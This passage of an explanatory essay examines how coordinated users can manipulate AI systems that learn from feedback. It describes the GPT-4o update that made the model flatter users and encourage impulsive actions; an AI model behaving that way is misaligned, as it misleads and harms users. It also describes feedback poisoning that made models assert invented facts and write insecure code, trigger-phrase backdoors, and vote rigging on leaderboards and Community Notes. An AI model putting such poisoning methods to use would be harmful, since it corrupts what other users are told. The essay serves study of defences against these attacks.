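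Such a record supplies the fact missing from Bara's proof. If it shows that one user only copied the other's answer, the company can stay at 70%. But a record that two reports share a source does not establish how much the later report adds, because a second reader may notice something the first missed. When Bara's analysis accounted for the shared memo but assumed that the model's reading errors were independent, coverage fell as low as 85%. The errors had a correlation of about 0.72, because the model tended to misread the same memo in the same way. Accounting for this correlation brought coverage back to 94–95%.

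A record can show that two reports have a common source, but it cannot rule one out. Bara gives the example of separate datasets that sample the same population. Two users may likewise cite different articles without knowing that both journalists relied on the same press release. Language models also draw on what they learned in training, which no list of documents includes. A model asked only to paraphrase a user's report might correct a date from memory, and other models might have learned the same date from the same website.

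Records also depend on users reporting their sources honestly. If a company gives more weight to independent answers, users who want influence have a reason to hide what they copied. Others may have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A journalist, for example, may want to show that two reports came from different people without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptographic proofs could one day make this possible, but leaves open how to design the proofs and how to give users an incentive to report sources truthfully.

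### When there are no mistakes to share

Copying is harder to detect when a question concerns what people value or want than when it concerns facts. The best clue in factual data is a shared mistake, and a preference, such as one for fewer corrections, isn't a mistake. That leaves only the agreement itself, which can have many causes other than copying. Berti-Equille and colleagues note that two people may rate the Star Wars films similarly because both like science fiction, and two sources may agree on a set of political questions because they share political beliefs.

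Agreement on a common preference is weak evidence of copying. If 90% of users like an answer, two independent users will both like it 81% of the time. If one copies the other, the figure is 90%, so seeing them agree multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.11. Agreement on a rare preference is stronger evidence, unless the users share a reason for it. If only 1% of users want corrections read aloud, the same calculation multiplies the odds by 100, but many of those users may be blind, which would explain the match without any copying. A system that treated rare agreement as a sign of copying would give less weight to people with unusual needs.

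Methods that learn whom to trust have a similar fault. Hosseini and colleagues assume that one set of scores is right for everybody, so an annotator who consistently disagrees with it receives negative trust. If the disagreement is about values, the method reverses a minority's sincere preferences and counts them as further support for the majority. Rating schemes that require agreement between people who usually disagree at least leave the minority's answers unchanged, although they can reject something that only one group needs.

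The timing and wording of answers can still reveal coordination. If, within an hour, 400 users ask for a switch to turn off corrections and all give the same wrong date for the assistant's last update, they almost certainly copied their text from one source. The copying does not show whether they want the switch, so the company would have to ask some of them separately, in a form that the organiser had not prepared them for.

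## What small coordinated groups have done to systems that learn from users

If a company trains an assistant on users' ratings, one determined user may be able to change what it tells everyone else. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this on two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Qwen 2.5-7B. They simulated an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could ask questions and rate the answers but could not write the answers or edit the training data. In the main experiments, they trained a model on 2,000 rated examples, 10% from the attacker and the rest from ordinary feedback.

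One of the attacker's aims was to make the model, Zephyr, assert that invented things exist, such as an animal called a wag. In two-choice questions about these inventions, Zephyr chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. An attacker with privileged access, who could put examples straight into the training data, raised the figure to 97%. The model's general ability hardly changed, so a company that checked only general-knowledge scores would not have noticed either attack. Zephyr's score on a short test of general knowledge was 63.2% before the privileged attack and 62.9% after it, and stayed around 60% after the ordinary one.

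The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 2,000 examples, the model still gave its usual answers to open questions about the invented animal. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, only 16% of the model's open answers were false. Insecure code was easier to promote, and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions to open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can strengthen something a model already does more easily than it can teach the model a new fact. They also tried direct preference optimization in place of their main training method. They call the effects comparable, but report far lower figures, at 11% for two-choice questions and 5% for open ones.

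The cause in this experiment was duplication. One person's 200 ratings entered the training set as if 200 people had each given one.

### Why a large crowd may not dilute a few bad ratings

Hillel and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. This suggests that honest feedback from a growing user base may not drown out an attacker's. In their test, which used false financial news, the model preferred the false version 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones.

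Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in much larger experiments. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained the larger models on more text, but 250 documents were enough at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A hundred documents were too few. In fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from sample answers, the number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

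These experiments used planted documents and sample answers, not ratings. Further training on clean text weakened the effect, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the full training of a commercial assistant. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that a small share of bad data is harmless.

The jury theorems concern people who all answer the same question, so the success of these small groups doesn't contradict them. Ordinary text never contains the trigger phrase, so nothing in it counteracts the planted documents. Likewise, the attacker supplies only 10% of all ratings but is the only one who rates answers about wags.

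A large crowd gives good protection against a small coordinated group on questions that many users answer, such as whether an assistant should correct mistakes unasked. It gives much less on a rare disease or a small firm's reputation. Suppose 250 accounts endorse a false claim about a small firm, only one honest user in 10,000 rates an answer about the firm, and 60% of those who do reject the claim. It would take more than 1,250 honest raters, and so more than 12.5 million honest users, to expect a majority of all raters to reject the claim.

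### Tay and the flattering update

The best-known attack on a system that learns from users targeted Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay was soon posting offensive messages. Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", as PCWorld reported, but did not say how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to repeat phrases after them, and that Tay had also added those phrases to its vocabulary. If Tay only repeated what it was told, the number of attackers mattered little, because one user could have produced the same messages. But if Tay also learned the phrases, the attackers changed what it said to other people. Microsoft's account supports coordination as the cause but leaves open whether Tay learned anything from the attackers.

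In April 2025, without any attack, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. In an early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It said the ratings had probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

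To the extent that the ratings contributed, the cause was a bias the raters shared. Millions of people can like being agreed with even if they never see one another's ratings, and collecting more ratings does not correct this bias.

OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. The trial was a poor check on the training data because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users liked flattery, a flattering model would score well in both training and the trial. There were far fewer testers, but they judged the model by a different standard, so their doubts were evidence that the trial could not provide.

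A rating records what someone likes just after reading an answer, so good ratings don't establish that users got what they wanted. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concedes that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promises to block future releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

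### Votes on a leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes, much as a reward model does. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), every major AI lab uses the leaderboard, and the business behind it has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Companies therefore have a strong reason to care about moving up or down a few places in the ranking.

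*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many false votes it would take to change a model's rank, using a simulation with about 1.7 million real votes. Hiding the models' names gave little protection, since a simple program could recognise a chosen model's answers with about 95% accuracy. Raising one of the top five models by one place took between 322 and 1,236 false votes. The attacker also had to wait for the right model to appear, so moving the second-placed model into first took 696 votes but about 45,000 visits.

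*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of visits needed to raise a model's ranking to hundreds by also voting in contests between other models. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote that raises the scores of a model's past opponents also raises the model's own score. Both studies used simulations, and as of January 2025 Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking.

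A few votes can decide first place even when every voter is honest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang et al., 2026) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes could change Chatbot Arena's top model. In one set of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. On MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written prompts, changing the winner required removing 2.74% of the votes. This fragility comes from close races rather than coordination, but a close race also lets a coordinated group change the winner with few votes.

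Companies can distort a ranking without any false votes by publishing only their best results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies 27 model versions that Meta tested privately on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a typical error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that publishes only that score benefits from luck. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that this bias soon disappears as new votes arrive.

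### Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on X, tries to discount one kind of shared bias directly. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A large majority is not enough to get a note published. People who usually disagree must both find it helpful. Meta uses a similar algorithm, and TikTok and Google have similar systems. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a study by Stanford researchers and X's own team, give the core of the method. It models the rating that user u gives to note n as

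$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how much more lenient this user is than others. The term f_u is the user's position on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from past ratings, and f_n is the note's slant on the same scale. The note's helpfulness score is i_n, and X normally shows the note only if this score exceeds 0.40.

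For a single note, the calculation amounts to fitting a line to the ratings, plotted against the raters' positions. The line's slope is the note's slant. The helpfulness score is the line's height at the middle of the scale minus the raters' usual leniency. In the table, raters are at either +0.5 or −0.5, and their usual leniency is 0.34. The figures leave out a penalty that the real algorithm applies to large values.

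| Left-hand camp: "helpful" | Right-hand camp: "helpful" | Overall share | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% | 0.16 |
| 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.16 |
| 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.46 |

Only the third note passes. The second has the most support but fails because all of it comes from one camp, and adding more raters from that camp would not help.

This method removes the influence of one common cause, the viewpoint that divides the raters. X measures that viewpoint on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation. If raters on both sides have read the same mistaken article about a medicine, their errors do not depend on where they fall on that scale, so the method counts their agreement as real support.

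The algorithm also relies on accurately estimating each rater's viewpoint, which it infers from past ratings. A group can therefore build rating histories that place its accounts in different camps, then have them all support one note. If ten accounts posing as members of the right-hand camp rated the second note in the table as helpful, that camp would appear to be split 10 to 10, and the note's score would rise from 0.16 to 0.41, just enough for publication. In a simple majority vote, the same ten accounts would raise the note's support only from 90% to 91%.

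Selvam and colleagues measured this weakness in a simulation with X's real ratings. They estimated how many added ratings from false accounts would push notes less than two weeks old over the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for 7% of the notes with below-median scores, if the accounts held positions that the researchers had reached in a simulation. The figure was 10.7% if the accounts could take more extreme positions, which some real users hold. They put the cost at about $30 a note, nearly all of it for phone numbers to verify the accounts. The simulation covered only the core algorithm, without X's other safeguards.

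Coordinated raters can also keep helpful notes from appearing. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, so they knew which notes were helpful. Some raters worked together to mark down helpful notes with a particular slant. The suppression became visible when these raters made up about 5% of the total. At about 20%, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while other notes were unaffected.

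Raters who marked down every helpful note, without coordinating, did even more damage. When they made up about 12% of all raters, no helpful notes were published. The algorithm has a filter that removes raters who often disagree with its final decisions, which worked well when there were few bad raters. At about 12%, they had changed the decisions so much that the filter no longer caught them.

Honest raters caused many errors too. The algorithm left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in most simulated conditions, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. So a low publication rate on its own is weak evidence of an attack. A sudden fall in the rate for notes of one slant is stronger evidence, since coordinated raters cut the publication rate of the notes they targeted from about 20% to 1%.

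The two studies model very different groups. X's data include about 1.15 million raters, so 5% of them would be nearly 58,000 people. Truong and colleagues assume that bad raters are scattered across notes like other raters, whereas Selvam and colleagues let them concentrate on one note. As with the invented animal, the number of honest people who take part in a single decision is what matters, not the number who use the system.

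### How much the defences help

Capping each user's weight is the most direct defence against duplication. If training used at most five ratings from each account, the attacker in Hillel's experiment would need 40 accounts to supply 200 ratings. If Chatbot Arena limited each account to 100 visits, an attacker would need 450 accounts to make the 45,000 visits that moved a model from second place to first. A cap helps only if the attacker can't easily open more accounts, so it needs identity checks. Even then, it wouldn't stop 200 real people from each giving one dishonest rating.

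A system can also choose which users to ask for ratings. X now recalculates each note's score from ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if this score differs too much from the original. An attacker can still rate any note, but can't easily arrange to be asked. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of accounts could influence a given note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost from about $30 to $3,000. This estimate doesn't measure how often real attacks succeed. In a separate check, X leaves out the most active 0.1% of raters. It also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes. Both measures make it harder to reuse accounts for many notes.

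*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes a test that looks for unusual voters on Chatbot Arena by comparing each user's votes with what a typical user would choose. The test caught simulated attackers who voted at random whenever their chosen model was absent, but it failed when they followed the public ranking in those contests instead. The site could catch these attackers too by publishing a slightly false ranking, but honest readers would also see it.

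Another approach is to assume that some limited share of the data is false and to accept only conclusions that hold whichever part that is. Suppose a share q of all comparisons favours an answer, and at most a share ε is false. The share of honest comparisons that favour the answer, h, must then satisfy

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If 54% of comparisons favour unasked corrections and up to 5% of comparisons may be false, then between 52% and 57% of the honest comparisons favour them, so most honest users favour corrections. If up to 10% may be false, the range is 49% to 60%, and the company can't tell which side has the majority. More data doesn't narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing which comparisons are false.

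The company must also set the limit separately for each question. Hillel's experiment would have stayed within an overall limit of 10%, yet every rating about wags was false, so no way of combining the ratings could have recovered an honest opinion about wags. An and Du list robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

### Sincere groups that organise

Many of these defences would also reduce the influence of people with a legitimate complaint. Suppose an assistant with 100,000 users recommends exercise to people with a rare illness that exercise makes worse. A patients' association asks its members to report the advice. Within a week 300 of them do, many in the same words, and in the company's logs their reports look much like a campaign to manipulate the assistant.

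A cap on each user's weight would do the 300 patients little harm, because they would still have 300 votes. A few might lose out, such as those whose carer reports for several patients from one account. Other defences would harm the group more. A search for accounts that act together would flag the patients, and so would a test for unusual preferences. A random 1% sample of users would include only about three of them.

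Training that tolerates false data has a deeper problem, which is that it also limits the influence of accurate data. If a method gives nearly the same result whatever any 1% of users do, it must also do so whatever these 300 patients do, since they are only 0.3% of users. The method cannot protect the company from every small group and still respond to the ones that are right, so it would need further evidence to tell which ones are right.

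If the company counts ratings separately for each question, the patients may be most of the people who rate answers about their illness. They could change the advice even though they are a tiny share of all users. But an attacker can also take advantage of having few other raters, so the company has to choose between letting small groups change the answers on rare subjects and letting no one change them.

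The company can avoid some of this dilemma by using the reports to decide what to investigate. Three hundred complaints about one piece of medical advice are a good reason to check the research, even if the company suspects a campaign. If the complaints are false, it has wasted some staff time but has not given anyone bad advice. It could also ask a random sample of people with the illness what happened when they exercised.

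When a group wants something for itself, the company can often limit who is affected. If blind users organise to ask for corrections read aloud, a setting that each user controls would meet their request without changing the assistant for anyone else. The company then does not need to work out whether they coordinated. This does not work for the advice about exercise. A special version for people who report the illness would help them if the association is right and harm them if it is wrong, so the company still has to find out whether the claim is true.
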